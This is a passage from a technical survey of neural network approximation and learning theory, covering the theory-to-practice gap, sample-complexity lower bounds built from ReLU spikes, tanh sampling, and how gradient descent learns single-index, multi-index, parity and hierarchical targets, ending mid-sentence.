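Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals*, reduce the role of the number of variables on which the input functions depend, $d$. Their convolutional network reads an input function at finitely many points, which can be random, and extracts a few important coefficients. A fully connected network then computes the functional from these. If the inputs have mixed smoothness of order $\alpha$ and the functional is Lipschitz, the error with $N$ nonzero parameters is of order

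$$(\log N)^{-(\alpha-3/2)}$$

times a power of $\log\log N$, and $d$ affects only that power. The main factor still falls very slowly. For $\alpha=3.5$, ignoring the $\log\log N$ factor, reducing the error tenfold from a million parameters takes about $10^{19}$. For general Lipschitz functionals, the bump argument rules out any rate that is a power of $N$.

Faster rates need more structure in the operator. Lanthaler and Stuart found such structure in Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe moving fronts and optimal control. Until fronts collide, one can solve such an equation by following separate curves called characteristics. Each curve depends only on its own position, slope and value, so a network has to learn a map between finitely many numbers instead of between functions. The required network size then grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, but the exponent still increases with the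 number of space variables.

Li and colleagues also cite results from 2022 and 2025 on Barron-type functionals, which have dimension-free rates for the same reason that Barron functions do.

Analytic dependence on the input also helps. Suppose the coefficient in an elliptic equation is $1+\sum_jy_j\psi_j(x)$, where the functions $\psi_j$ are fixed and shrink as $j$ grows, and the inputs $y_j$ lie between $-1$ and 1. The solution is then an analytic function of infinitely many variables. In its Taylor series, the coefficient of a term such as $y_2^3y_7$ is roughly the size of $\psi_2$ cubed times the size of $\psi_7$, so only a few terms matter, as Cheridito and colleagues note about networks built on such series. Cohen, DeVore and Schwab proved that if the sizes of the $\psi_j$ fall like $j^{-3}$ and are small enough to keep the equation's coefficient positive, the best $m$ terms give an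 error that falls almost as fast as $m^{-2}$, however many variables there are. As in weighted spaces, this works only because later variables matter less.

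## How many samples it takes to find the network

The theorems on differential equations, like most of those before them, show that some small network comes close to the target. Someone who has only samples of the target must also find that network. For ReLU networks, an error of $N^{-\alpha}$ with $N$ parameters does not guarantee an error of $n^{-\alpha}$ with $n$ samples, and the difference between the two rates is known as the theory-to-practice gap. One might expect the rates to match, because a network with $N$ parameters has $N$ unknowns, which about $N$ samples should determine. They do match for polynomials, which reach the rate $s/d$ for functions with $s$ derivatives whether one counts coefficients or well-chosen samples.

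### A class defined by its networks

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that the gap exists. Their function class takes for granted what approximation theorems prove for other classes. Fix a rate $\alpha>0$ and a maximum number of layers $L$, counting the output layer. The class contains every function $f$ on the unit cube with $|f|\le1$ that has the following property: for every $N$, some ReLU network with at most $N$ non-zero parameters, none larger than 1 in size, has a uniform error of at most $N^{-\alpha}$. (They also treat weight limits that grow with $N$.)

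The number of bits needed to describe these functions to accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows hardly faster than $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$. Measured by metric entropy, the class therefore gets easier without limit as $\alpha$ increases, but the number of samples needed does not follow the same pattern.

### A spike between the samples

The proof uses a narrow spike at a point $y$:

$$g(x)=\max\big(0,\;1-M(|x_1-y_1|+\dots+|x_d-y_d|)\big).$$

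A small network can still require many samples to find. For a point $y$ in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, let $g(x)=\sigma\left(1-M\sum_{i=1}^d|x_i-y_i|\right)$, where $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$. This function equals 1 at $y$ and 0 wherever some coordinate differs from that of $y$ by at least $1/M$. Since $|t|=\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)$, a network with two hidden layers and $2d+1$ neurons represents $g$ exactly. For $d=100$, that is 201 neurons with at most 602 non-zero parameters. But if the number of samples $n$ is less than $(M/2)^d$, the cubes of side $2/M$ centered at the samples have total volume less than 1, so they can't cover the unit cube. For any $y$ outside them, $g$ and $-g$ are both 0 at every sample, so no method can distinguish them from the samples.

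To belong to the class, the spike may have to be lower. Let $h$ be its height, so that its slope is $hM$. Weights of at most 1 still allow steep slopes, because a network can add up many copies of the same neuron. With $N$ parameters in $L$ layers, slopes can reach the order of $N^k$, where $k$ is $L/2$ rounded down. Once $N$ exceeds about $(hM)^{1/k}$, a network therefore represents the spike exactly. For smaller $N$, the network that always returns zero has error $h$, which is good enough if $h\le N^{-\alpha}$. Both conditions hold if $h$ is a small multiple of

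$$M^{-\alpha/(\alpha+k)} .$$

With $M$ slightly above $2n^{1/d}$, the samples miss the spike, and the uniform error is at least of order

$$n^{-\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+k}} .$$

Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that this exponent is exact for $L\ge3$, even for methods that use randomness. The exponent stays below $1/d$ however large $\alpha$ is. If the number of layers may grow without limit, no rate that is a positive power of $1/n$ is possible. They add that weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, does not change these limits.

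A slow rate alone does not establish the curse of dimensionality, although this one has been described that way. For $\alpha=2$, every function in the class is within 0.01 of a network with 10 non-zero parameters, and such a network reads at most 10 inputs. Sampling every group of 20 inputs on a fine grid, with all other inputs set to zero, is enough to tell two such networks apart. The number of samples needed for a fixed error therefore grows no faster than a power of $d$, although that power is large. The slow rate appears only at very small errors, much as it did for functions with Lipschitz constant $1/d$. Showing the curse requires networks whose size grows with $d$.

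### Other error measures and operators

Average errors are less sensitive to spikes. The $L^p$ error is the $p$-th root of the average of $|f(x)-P(x)|^p$, so $p=2$ gives the root-mean-square error, and larger values of $p$ put more weight on large deviations. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, proved that the exponent in $n$ is at most

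$$\frac1p+\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+k} .$$

The proof places one spike of height $h$ at random, with a random sign. For $M=4n^{1/d}$, the cubes of side $2/M$ around the $n$ samples have total volume $2^{-d}$, so the samples miss the spike for at least half of its possible positions. The method then receives only zeros, whichever sign the spike has, so its average error over the two signs is at least the spike's $L^p$ norm. This norm is of order $h\,n^{-1/p}$ because the spike occupies a volume of order $1/n$.

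For the root-mean-square error, the exponent is therefore at most $1/2+1/d$, down from the limit of $3/2$ in the 2021 paper. It is still unknown whether the true limit is $1/p$ alone. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that some method achieves an exponent of at least $1/(2+2/\alpha)$ in every dimension, and this lower bound approaches $1/2$ as $\alpha$ grows. For $\alpha=2$ and $L=3$, the table gives the factors by which to multiply the number of samples $n$ to halve the error, once $n$ is large enough for the rates to apply.

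| Number of inputs $d$ | Factor in parameters $N$ | Factor in samples $n$, root-mean-square error | Factor in samples $n$, uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | at least 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | at least 3.4 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 1.4 | at least 3.9 | $1.4\times10^{45}$ |

The result extends to operators. The theorem's architectures, which include DeepONets and Fourier neural operators, first reduce the input function to a list of numbers and then apply a network. For every $d$, the corresponding class contains hard functions of $d$ such numbers, so the limit above holds for every $d$ at once. The exponent is therefore at most $1/p$, no matter how few parameters the operators need. For uniform error over a compact convex set of inputs with infinitely many dimensions, Grohs and colleagues show that the error cannot fall as fast as any positive power of $1/n$.

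### Sample counts for a given network

These theorems leave their constants unspecified. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, give explicit numbers. Suppose a method recovers every ReLU network with $d$ inputs, $L\ge3$ layers, up to $3d$ neurons per hidden layer and weights of size at most $c$, with a uniform error of at most $\varepsilon$. Then it needs

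$$n\ge\Big(\frac{c^L(3d)^{L-1}}{1536\,d\,\varepsilon}\Big)^d$$

samples, even if it chooses each point in light of the earlier values. Their example has $d=15$, $L=7$, $c=2$ and $\varepsilon=1/1024$. A network of that shape has 11,116 parameters, and the bound is about $10^{160}$ samples.

Part of this number comes from the scale of the outputs. With all weights equal to 2, such a network can return values above $10^{13}$, so an error of $1/1024$ is an extreme demand. But the obstacle also exists for networks with small weights and outputs between 0 and 1. At a corner $y$ of the unit cube, each $|x_j-y_j|$ equals either $x_j$ or $1-x_j$, so the spike with $M=1$ is a single ReLU neuron with weights $\pm1$:

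$$g_y(x)=\sigma\big(1-|x_1-y_1|-\dots-|x_d-y_d|\big).$$

There are $2^d$ such neurons, and at most two of them are non-zero at any sample point. With fewer than $2^{d-1}$ samples, some neuron $g_y$ is therefore zero at every sample. The samples of $g_y$ and $-g_y$ are then identical, so the method has an error of at least 1 on one of them. For $d=100$, avoiding this error takes at least $6\times10^{29}$ samples. This minimum doubles with every added input while the error stays fixed, so even a network with one neuron is subject to the curse of dimensionality in the strict sense.

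A strict enough limit on the weights removes the obstacle. Suppose the absolute values of the neuron's hundred weights may add up to at most 1, instead of 100. A corner spike of the same width then has a height of only 0.01, so a method with a target error of 0.1 can ignore it. A spike of height 0.1 has to be ten times as wide. Each sample then detects spikes at up to $1.3\times10^{14}$ of the $1.3\times10^{30}$ corners, so at least $10^{16}$ samples are still necessary. For an error of 0.3, the same argument requires only about 3,700 samples. For an error of 0.5, one sample at the centre of the cube is enough, because the output of a neuron within the limit never differs from its value at the centre by more than 0.5. To remove the obstacle at smaller target errors, the limit has to shrink in proportion, until it permits only nearly constant functions.

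Berner and colleagues find a similar pattern for whole networks. If the squared weights in each layer add up to at most 4, the lower bound in their example drops from $10^{160}$ to $7\times10^{15}$ samples. If they add up to at most 1, it drops below one sample and becomes informative only for errors under $1/11{,}520$. The stricter class could still be hard, since the paper's best upper bound for it is about $10^{54}$ samples, and the authors suspect that neither bound is sharp.

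### Why the good estimation rates still hold

Barron's estimation bound and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem imply that a moderate number of samples is enough for classes that contain such neurons. The main difference is that both results bound the average error. For $d=100$, the corner neuron has a root-mean-square size of about $10^{-81}$ over the cube, so missing it adds almost nothing to that error. The same holds for other data distributions, provided the error is averaged over the distribution the samples come from. A region that $n$ random samples all miss usually has a probability of order $1/n$ or less.

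Counting networks turns this into a guarantee. If each of the example network's 11,116 parameters is stored in 32 bits, there are at most $2^{355{,}712}$ different networks. If one of them is the target, any other network that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs matches $n$ random samples with probability below $0.99^n$. With 25 million samples, the probability that even one such network matches all of them is far below 1%. So 25 million samples are almost always enough to find a network that agrees with the target on at least 99% of inputs, while the lower bound for high accuracy on every input was $10^{160}$ samples.

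For Barron functions in the Fourier sense, Voigtlaender (2022), in *$L^p$ sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space*, worked out the effect of the error measure exactly. With exact values at well-chosen points, the best possible $L^p$ error is of order

$$n^{-\frac1{\max(p,2)}-\frac1d},$$

up to logarithmic factors whose power stays bounded as $d$ grows. For $d=100$, halving the root-mean-square error takes about 4 times as many samples, and halving the uniform error takes $2^{100}$ times as many. The metric entropy of the class decreases at the same rate in both cases. The method behind the upper bound is compressed sensing, which looks for an expansion with few large coefficients by minimising the sum of their absolute values. Voigtlaender also shows that methods that depend linearly on the samples suffer from the curse for $p\ge2$. How the constants depend on $d$ is left open,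 so the good rate may set in only at very large $n$.

None of this contradicts the limit of $1/2+1/d$ for average error. Barron's bound corresponds to a root-mean-square error of order $n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms, and Schmidt-Hieber's theorem to $n^{-1/3}$ for parts with two inputs and two derivatives. Both rates are slower than the fastest rate the limit allows. The gap theorems rule out a stronger result, a sampling rate that keeps improving as $\alpha$ grows.

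Bounds on the parts of a compositional function also limit the spikes. In Grohs and Voigtlaender's class, slopes can grow with the size of the network. Schmidt-Hieber's class uses one bound $K$ on the derivatives of every part, so spikes cannot get steeper as $n$ grows. If every part has $s$ bounded derivatives, so does the whole function, and any spike that $n$ samples miss has height at most of the classical order $n^{-s/d}$. At this rate, halving the uniform error for $d=100$ and $s=2$ still takes about $10^{15}$ times as many samples.

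### Exact samples of tanh networks

The spike relies on ReLU to be exactly zero away from its centre. Tanh networks cannot form such a spike because they are analytic, and an analytic function that is zero on an open region is zero everywhere. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) use analyticity to show that $2N+1$ exact samples determine any tanh network of a given layout with $N$ parameters, for almost every choice of sample points. With tanh in place of ReLU, the network in the example above would need only 22,233 samples.

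They also bound the error when the data are slightly wrong. Suppose the parameters lie in a fixed compact set that excludes degenerate cases, such as two neurons in a layer with identical weights. If every observation is off by at most $\epsilon_1$ and the fitted network misses the observations by at most $\epsilon_2$, its uniform distance from the true network is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\delta} .$$

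The number $\delta>0$ depends on the parameter set and the sample points, and the theorem gives no lower bound for it. It can be extremely small. In one variable, a bump made of two tanh neurons with weights of 500 falls to about $e^{-100}$, or $10^{-43}$, at a distance of 0.1 from its edge. If all the samples lie farther away than that, and the parameter set contains both the bump and its negative, then $\delta$ is at most about $10^{-43}$. Any realistic measurement noise would hide the difference between the two functions, even though exact samples would reveal it.

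When samples are rounded, learning tanh networks can again require many of them. *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026) shows that some localised tanh networks give the same rounded samples as the zero function. The $L^p$ error from $n$ samples is therefore at least of order $n^{-1/p}$, for $n$ up to a threshold that can grow exponentially with depth. This rate is close to the limit for ReLU networks in high dimension.

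### Experiments on the gap

The gap first appeared in experiments. In *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, Adcock and Dexter (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks on smooth functions, such as $\log(\sin(10x)+2)+\sin x$, and piecewise smooth ones, in dimensions including one, two, four and eight. They repeated each test on 20 training sets of random points, usually with no more than about 1,000 points each. Even for extremely smooth functions, the networks rarely got beyond four correct digits, while compressed sensing with polynomials reliably reached six or seven.

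The spike argument cannot explain this result, because both methods use samples of the same smooth functions, and the polynomials show that those samples contain enough information for higher accuracy. The shortfall must come from which of the networks that fit the samples training finds. Adcock and Dexter set double-precision training to stop at a mean squared error of $5\times10^{-16}$ on the samples, or about eight digits of accuracy, so the networks could fit the samples far better than they fitted the function between them.

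On piecewise constant functions, which have jumps, the networks were not very accurate and got worse as the dimension grew, but the polynomial method failed altogether. The paper also cites a study of differential equations with many parameters, in which accuracy declined with dimension, though not exponentially.

Adcock and Dexter then proved that, for analytic functions, some architecture and training objective can match compressed sensing with the same number of samples. The network works by approximating polynomials, so it does no better than they do and also performs poorly on functions with jumps. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (2024) reviews later theorems of this type and concludes that they only partly close the gap between theory and practice, because they do not explain networks in which training adjusts every layer.

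Berner and colleagues tested the spike argument more directly. They generated "teacher" networks with random weights in one and three dimensions and trained "student" networks on 100 to 100,000 samples from each teacher. They did 8,640 training runs, with 40 teachers for each setting and several widths, batch sizes and random seeds. The uniform error was clearly larger than the average errors, and in one dimension it almost stopped improving as samples were added. In one run with 100 samples, the uniform error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error was 0.00039. The student had missed narrow spikes in the teacher that lay between the samples, as in the proof.

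The gap between average and maximum error was wider in a separate example, where a network trained on 1,000 samples of $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$ had a mean absolute error of 0.0028 but a maximum error of 0.19. These tests confirm that spikes in error occur in practice, but they use at most three variables, so they cannot show how the number of samples needed grows with $d$.

### What a finite-sample guarantee has to state

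The guarantee with 25 million samples is crude but complete. It specifies the class (networks of one layout with 32-bit parameters), the source of the samples (independent draws from the distribution on which the network will be used, with exact outputs), the error (the share of inputs with a wrong output), the risk of an unlucky sample, and the number of samples $n$, with no hidden constant. It also requires the network to match every sample, which one can check after training.

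In practical tasks, the target is usually not a member of the class, so the guarantee has to include the approximation error and specify how $N$ should grow with $n$. Noisy outputs can't be matched exactly, so the guarantee also has to state a tolerance. A guarantee based on the number of parameters also requires too many samples when networks are large. For the shallow MNIST network with 786,001 parameters, the same calculation gives 1.7 billion images, while the training set has 50,000. A useful guarantee for such networks has to measure their size by norms of the weights and give numerical values for those norms that trained networks satisfy.

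If an application needs accuracy on every input, as some security or engineering problems do, the guarantee must also rule out spikes with an explicit bound on slopes or higher derivatives. The guarantee can then be compared with the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve for the given class and sample points, which Krieg and Ullrich call the "radius of information". With exact data, every function in the class that fits the samples lies within twice this radius of the target, so the remaining task is to find such a function.

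## Whether training finds the network

Most estimation rates for neural networks hold only for a network that nearly minimises the training error. The theorems of Barron, Schmidt-Hieber and others require the best fit among networks that are small, sparse or limited in their weights. Networks in practice often fit their training data almost perfectly, but this alone doesn't ensure accurate predictions on new inputs. Wojtowytsch and E (2020) point out in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that gradient descent can make a wide enough network fit even random outputs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that gradient methods tend to find fits with small weights, which helps but doesn't guarantee that training reaches the minimiser.

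Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. What it can learn depends largely on how far the weights move.

### Networks whose weights barely move

In a very wide network with the usual random starting weights, tiny changes to all the weights add up to a large change in the output. Training then ends close to where it began, and a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

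$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

This is linear in the weights $\theta$, so training amounts to a kernel method. For fully connected networks of any depth and inputs of equal length, the prediction is the starting function plus a weighted sum $\sum_i a_i\,h(x\cdot x_i)$ over the training inputs $x_i$. The function $h$ depends on the architecture but not on the target.

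In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out what kernel methods learn when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. When the number of samples is well above $d^\ell$ and well below $d^{\ell+1}$, the best kernel method fits the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree $\ell$ and almost nothing else.

A dimension count explains the limit. Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree $k$ with no component of lower degree. Such polynomials form a space of dimension $D_k\approx d^k/k!$. With $n$ samples, the predictions lie in a space of dimension $n$, spanned by the functions $h(x\cdot x_i)$. The kernel and the data distribution are the same in every direction, so on average this space captures at most a fraction $n/D_k$ of the target's squared size. For $d=100$ and $k=3$, $D_k$ is 171,600, so with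 17,160 samples the average squared error is at least 90% of the target's squared size. For $d=784$, $D_3$ is about 81 million.

Growth like $d^k$ is not the curse of dimensionality if $k$ stays fixed. But a single ReLU neuron $\max(0,w\cdot x)$ has components of arbitrarily high degree. If $w\cdot x$ is roughly standard normal, the neuron's squared size is 0.5, and the components up to degree 3 account for all but 0.011 of it. Getting well below a squared error of 0.011 requires the degree-4 component, for which $D_4$ is 4.4 million at $d=100$. The degree needed for a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-4/3}$, and the number of samples a kernel needs is a power of $d$ whose exponent grows at the same rate. Kernels therefore avoid the curse on this target at any fixed error, but the problem is not tractable for them because the exponent grows as the error shrinks.

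Gradient descent that moves the weights freely learns a single neuron efficiently, as Mei, Bai and Montanari proved in 2016. Ghorbani and colleagues use this to separate trained networks from their linear approximations. In their simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, the linearised network did no better on the cubic target $\sum_i(x_i^3-3x_i)$ than a constant prediction. When they pointed the hidden neurons along the coordinate axes, fitting only the output weights gave a much lower error. Someone had to know the right directions, though, and the question is whether training can find them. (The even spread over a sphere also makes things hard for kernels. If the data lie near a subspace of few dimensions, Ghorbani and colleagues expect that smaller dimension to matter instead of $d$.)

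### Adding one neuron at a time

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) avoids the bad local minima of ordinary training by allowing infinitely many neurons and limiting the variation norm to at most $\delta$. The training error is then a convex function of the weights on the neurons. The classical conditional gradient method, also called Frank–Wolfe, minimises it as follows.

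1. Compute the residuals $g_i=y_i-f_t(x_i)$ of the current network $f_t$.
2. Find the neuron that correlates best with them, by maximising $\big|\frac1n\sum_ig_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i+b)\big|$ over all $w$ and $b$ of bounded size.
3. Shrink the current network slightly and add this neuron with a suitable weight.

After $t$ rounds, the mean squared training error is within order $\delta^2/t$ of the best possible. Bach also bounds the excess error. If the target is a sum of $k$ ReLU neurons, the bound is a multiple of $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the target depends on $s$ unknown directions, the bound is of order $\sqrt d\,n^{-1/(s+3)}\log n$. For two directions among 100 inputs, the exponent of $1/n$ is $1/5$, compared with $1/103$ without any assumption.

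The second step is the difficult one. With threshold neurons, which output 0 or 1, it requires finding the half-space that best separates positive from negative residuals. A hyperplane can separate a thousand points in ten dimensions in about $5\times10^{23}$ different ways, and the number grows exponentially with dimension. Guruswami and Raghavendra showed in 2009 that it is NP-hard to tell data on which some half-space makes at most 1% errors from data on which every half-space makes at least 49%. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a neuron within a constant factor of the best. Bach reports that the step is NP-hard for ReLU neurons as well. The convex substitutes he tried run in polynomial time, but their guarantees need exponentially many samples in $d$. He left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm keeps the good sample counts.

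NP-hardness concerns worst-case data sets, and a learner doesn't have to follow Bach's algorithm. Gradient descent could still succeed on typical data, so it is worth analysing directly.

### Training time in the infinite-width limit

Dividing the output of a shallow network by its number of neurons lets individual weights move far during training, even in the limit of infinite width. The network becomes a distribution of neurons that changes as training proceeds. Researchers call this the mean-field regime. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that, under suitable conditions, if training in this regime converges, it converges to a global minimum, but they gave no bound on how long this takes.

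Wojtowytsch and E found that the time can be very long. For some Lipschitz targets, the squared error cannot fall faster than about $t^{-4/(d-2)}$ in training time $t$. Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, extended this to targets with $r<d/2$ continuous derivatives, for which the limit is

$$t^{-\frac{4r}{d-2r}} .$$

The proof combines a bound on how fast weights grow with a bound on how large they must become.

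1. Gradient descent in continuous time covers a distance whose square is at most $t$ times the total drop in training error. The average squared size of a neuron's weights therefore grows at most linearly in $t$.
2. The network's Barron norm is at most a multiple of that average, so it also grows at most linearly.
3. The fooling-function argument that separated Barron functions from Lipschitz functions also works for $r$ derivatives. For $n$ well-chosen points, some function with $r$ bounded derivatives vanishes at all of them but has an integral of order $n^{-r/d}$. A Barron function of norm $\kappa$ can imitate it only if $\kappa n^{-1/2}$ is at least of that order. Solving for $n$ gives an error of order $\kappa^{-2r/(d-2r)}$.
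4. Setting $\kappa$ proportional to $t$ and squaring the error gives the result. (A construction that extends the one in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* combines the bad functions for different $n$ into a single target.)

For $d=100$ and $r=2$ the exponent is $8/96$, or $1/12$. Halving the squared error then takes 4,096 times as much training time, and reducing it tenfold takes $10^{12}$ times as much. For Lipschitz targets, halving the squared error takes about 24 million times as much. The argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons or samples, so increasing them doesn't help. The activation function matters somewhat, since Na and Yang's exponent rises from $1/12$ to $1/8$ for the square of ReLU.

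The theorem guarantees a large error at infinitely many times during training, but not at every late time, and the times it covers may be extremely far apart. Nobody has found an explicit target function of this kind. The constants may also depend on $d$, so the slow exponent alone does not prove that reaching a fixed mean-square error takes exponential time.

For uniform error, the first two steps are enough to prove that gradient descent can take time exponential in $d$. As the fooling function for $2^d$ points showed, some Lipschitz functions can be closely approximated uniformly only by networks whose Barron norm is exponential in $d$, and this norm grows at most linearly with training time.

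Wojtowytsch and E also trained networks with a single hidden layer of 1,500 neurons on 20,000 samples. When the target was a scaled version of the Barron function $|x-a|-|x+a|$, the error fell at nearly the same speed in every dimension they tried. When the target was $\max_i(x_i-a_i)-\max_i(-x_i-a_i)$, training slowed noticeably as $d$ grew. This second target is not a Barron function, although a deep ReLU network can compute it exactly with about $6d$ neurons. The slowdown is therefore due as much to the single hidden layer as to the training method. No theorem yet guarantees that training speed is nearly independent of dimension for Barron targets in general.

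### Targets that depend on one direction

The best-understood positive results concern single-index models, which are functions $f(x)=\varphi(u\cdot x)$ of one weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and $u$ is an unknown vector of length 1. Finding $u$ is the hard part, because once $u$ is known, the problem has only one variable.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) showed in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that the difficulty depends largely on one number, the information exponent $k^*$ of $\varphi$. It is the lowest degree, from 1 upwards, of a Hermite polynomial that correlates with $\varphi(z)$ when $z$ is standard normal. The Hermite polynomials are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and so on, and they are uncorrelated with each other for such $z$. The information exponent is 1 for ReLU,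 2 for $z^2$ and 3 for $z^3-3z$.

Consider a neuron with weight vector $w$ of length 1 and overlap $\rho=w\cdot u$. At a random start, $\rho$ is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.1 for $d=100$. The average gradient pulls $w$ towards $u$ with a force of order $\rho^{k^*-1}$, which is $10^{-4}$ for $k^*=5$. Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses each example for one step and then discards it, and this produces noise:

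- The random part of one example's gradient has length about $\sqrt d$. A step of size $\eta$ adds a random vector of length $\eta\sqrt d$, and rescaling $w$ to length 1 afterwards reduces the overlap by about $\eta^2d\rho/2$.
- The gain $\eta\rho^{k^*-1}$ must exceed this loss, so $\eta$ can be at most of order $\rho^{k^*-2}/d$.
- Doubling the overlap then takes about $\rho/(\eta\rho^{k^*-1})=d\,\rho^{-2(k^*-2)}$ steps. With $\rho=1/\sqrt d$, this equals $d^{k^*-1}$.

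Online SGD therefore needs about $d$ samples for $k^*=1$, about $d\log d$ for $k^*=2$, and about $d^{k^*-1}$ for $k^*\ge3$. As Ben Arous and colleagues note, nearly all the data goes into the initial search for an appreciable overlap, except in the simplest cases. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of roughly $d^{k^*-1}$ steps for standard SGD too, without the rescaling of $w$ that simplifies the analysis.

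This explains why, in an experiment from the discussion of Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, networks with 500 inputs failed to learn a single-index target from 250,000 samples. The target's information exponent was at least 5, so by the formula online SGD would need at least about $500^4$, or $6\times10^{10}$, samples.

In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of samples needed to about $d^{k^*/2}$ by running online SGD on a smoothed version of the loss. This matches a lower bound for methods that learn only from correlations between the outputs and functions of the inputs.

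Transforming the outputs first can further reduce the number of samples needed. If $y=z^3-3z$, then $y>2$ exactly when $z>2$, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. These inputs have a mean of $2.37\,u$, so averaging them gives an estimate of the direction $u$. For $d=100$, about 4,400 samples contain 100 such inputs, and their average, after rescaling, has an overlap of about 0.92 with $u$. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $d$, even though the information exponent is 3.

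Damian, Pillaud-Vivien, Lee and Bruna defined the generative exponent in 2024 as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the outputs can produce. They proved that $d^{k/2}$ samples, or $d$ if that is larger, suffice for generative exponent $k$, and that no method in two broad families can succeed with substantially fewer. The table compares sample counts for $d=100$, with constants set to 1.

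| $\varphi(z)$ | Information exponent | Kernel method | Online SGD | Smoothed loss | Transformed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^2-1$ | 2 | $10^4$ | 460 | 100 | 100 |
| $z^3-3z$ | 3 | $10^6$ | $10^4$ | 1,000 | 100 |
| $z^5-10z^3+15z$ | 5 | $10^{10}$ | $10^8$ | $10^5$ | 100 |

Every polynomial has generative exponent 1 or 2, but smooth Lipschitz functions can have arbitrarily large ones. Gradient descent can exploit the smaller exponent if it uses examples more than once, because a second step on the same example involves the square of that example's output. Lee, Oko, Suzuki and Wu proved in 2024 that a shallow network trained this way learns any polynomial $\varphi$ of fixed degree from about $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Online SGD therefore needs so many samples partly because it discards each example after one step.

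### Several directions, staircases and parities

Multi-index models depend on a few directions instead of one. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) studies sums $\sum_{j=1}^P\varphi(u_j\cdot x)$ with $P$ perpendicular directions. The degree-2 part of the sum determines the subspace the directions span but not the directions themselves, since rotating them within the subspace leaves $\sum_j(u_j\cdot x)^2$ unchanged. A part of higher degree $L$ distinguishes them. Online SGD can use the degree-2 part to find the subspace and then search only within it, which takes about $dP^{L-1}$ samples. For $d=1000$, $P=10$ and $L=4$, this is a million samples, compared with about $Pd^{L-1}$, or $10^{10}$, without the degree-2 part.

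Networks also learn functions of bits in stages. Let each $x_j$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and write the target as a sum of products of distinct variables. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the target's leap complexity by adding the products one at a time and counting the new variables each one introduces. The leap is the largest count, for the order that makes it smallest. They conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps, and they prove a version of this for normally distributed inputs under technical conditions.

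| Target | Leap | SGD steps for $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | $10^4$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | $10^6$ |

A single product is a parity, because it equals $-1$ exactly when an odd number of the chosen variables do. Parities offer no intermediate success for training to build on. Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network on parities of a few variables. The error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew like $d$ to a power proportional to the number of variables in the parity.

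For parities of any size, each inexact average rules out few of the $2^d$ candidates, as on the folded curve, so the number of averages needed grows exponentially with $d$. If the averages have errors of up to $\tau$, an average of $y\,q(x)$ with $|q|\le1$ that comes out near zero rules out at most about $1/\tau^2$ parities, so finding the right one takes about $\tau^2\,2^d$ averages. With $d=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, the error from averaging a million samples, this is about $10^{24}$.

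Yet shallow networks of polynomial size can represent parities, and about 110 exact samples almost always determine a parity of 100 variables. Gaussian elimination then finds it quickly, since each sample is a linear equation modulo 2. For parities, the curse of dimensionality therefore affects only training by averages.

This limit comes from the training method, and it doesn't hold for every form of gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon proved in 2020 that SGD using one example at a time can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn, if one designs the network and its starting weights for the purpose. The network then carries out the polynomial-time algorithm step by step. Nobody trains networks this way, but the theorem shows that lower bounds for SGD must assume something about the starting weights or the noise.

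### Hierarchical data

Deep networks learn some compositional tasks from moderate amounts of data. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2024) designed the random hierarchy model to measure how much data such tasks require. In its simplest form, each of $C$ classes can expand into any of $p$ pairs of symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of $p$ pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on for $L$ levels. The input is the final string of $d=2^L$ symbols, and the task is to name the class. The rules are random, but no two classes or symbols can expand into the same pair, so the input always determines the class.

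Deep convolutional networks needed about

$$C\,p^L=C\,d^{\log_2p}$$

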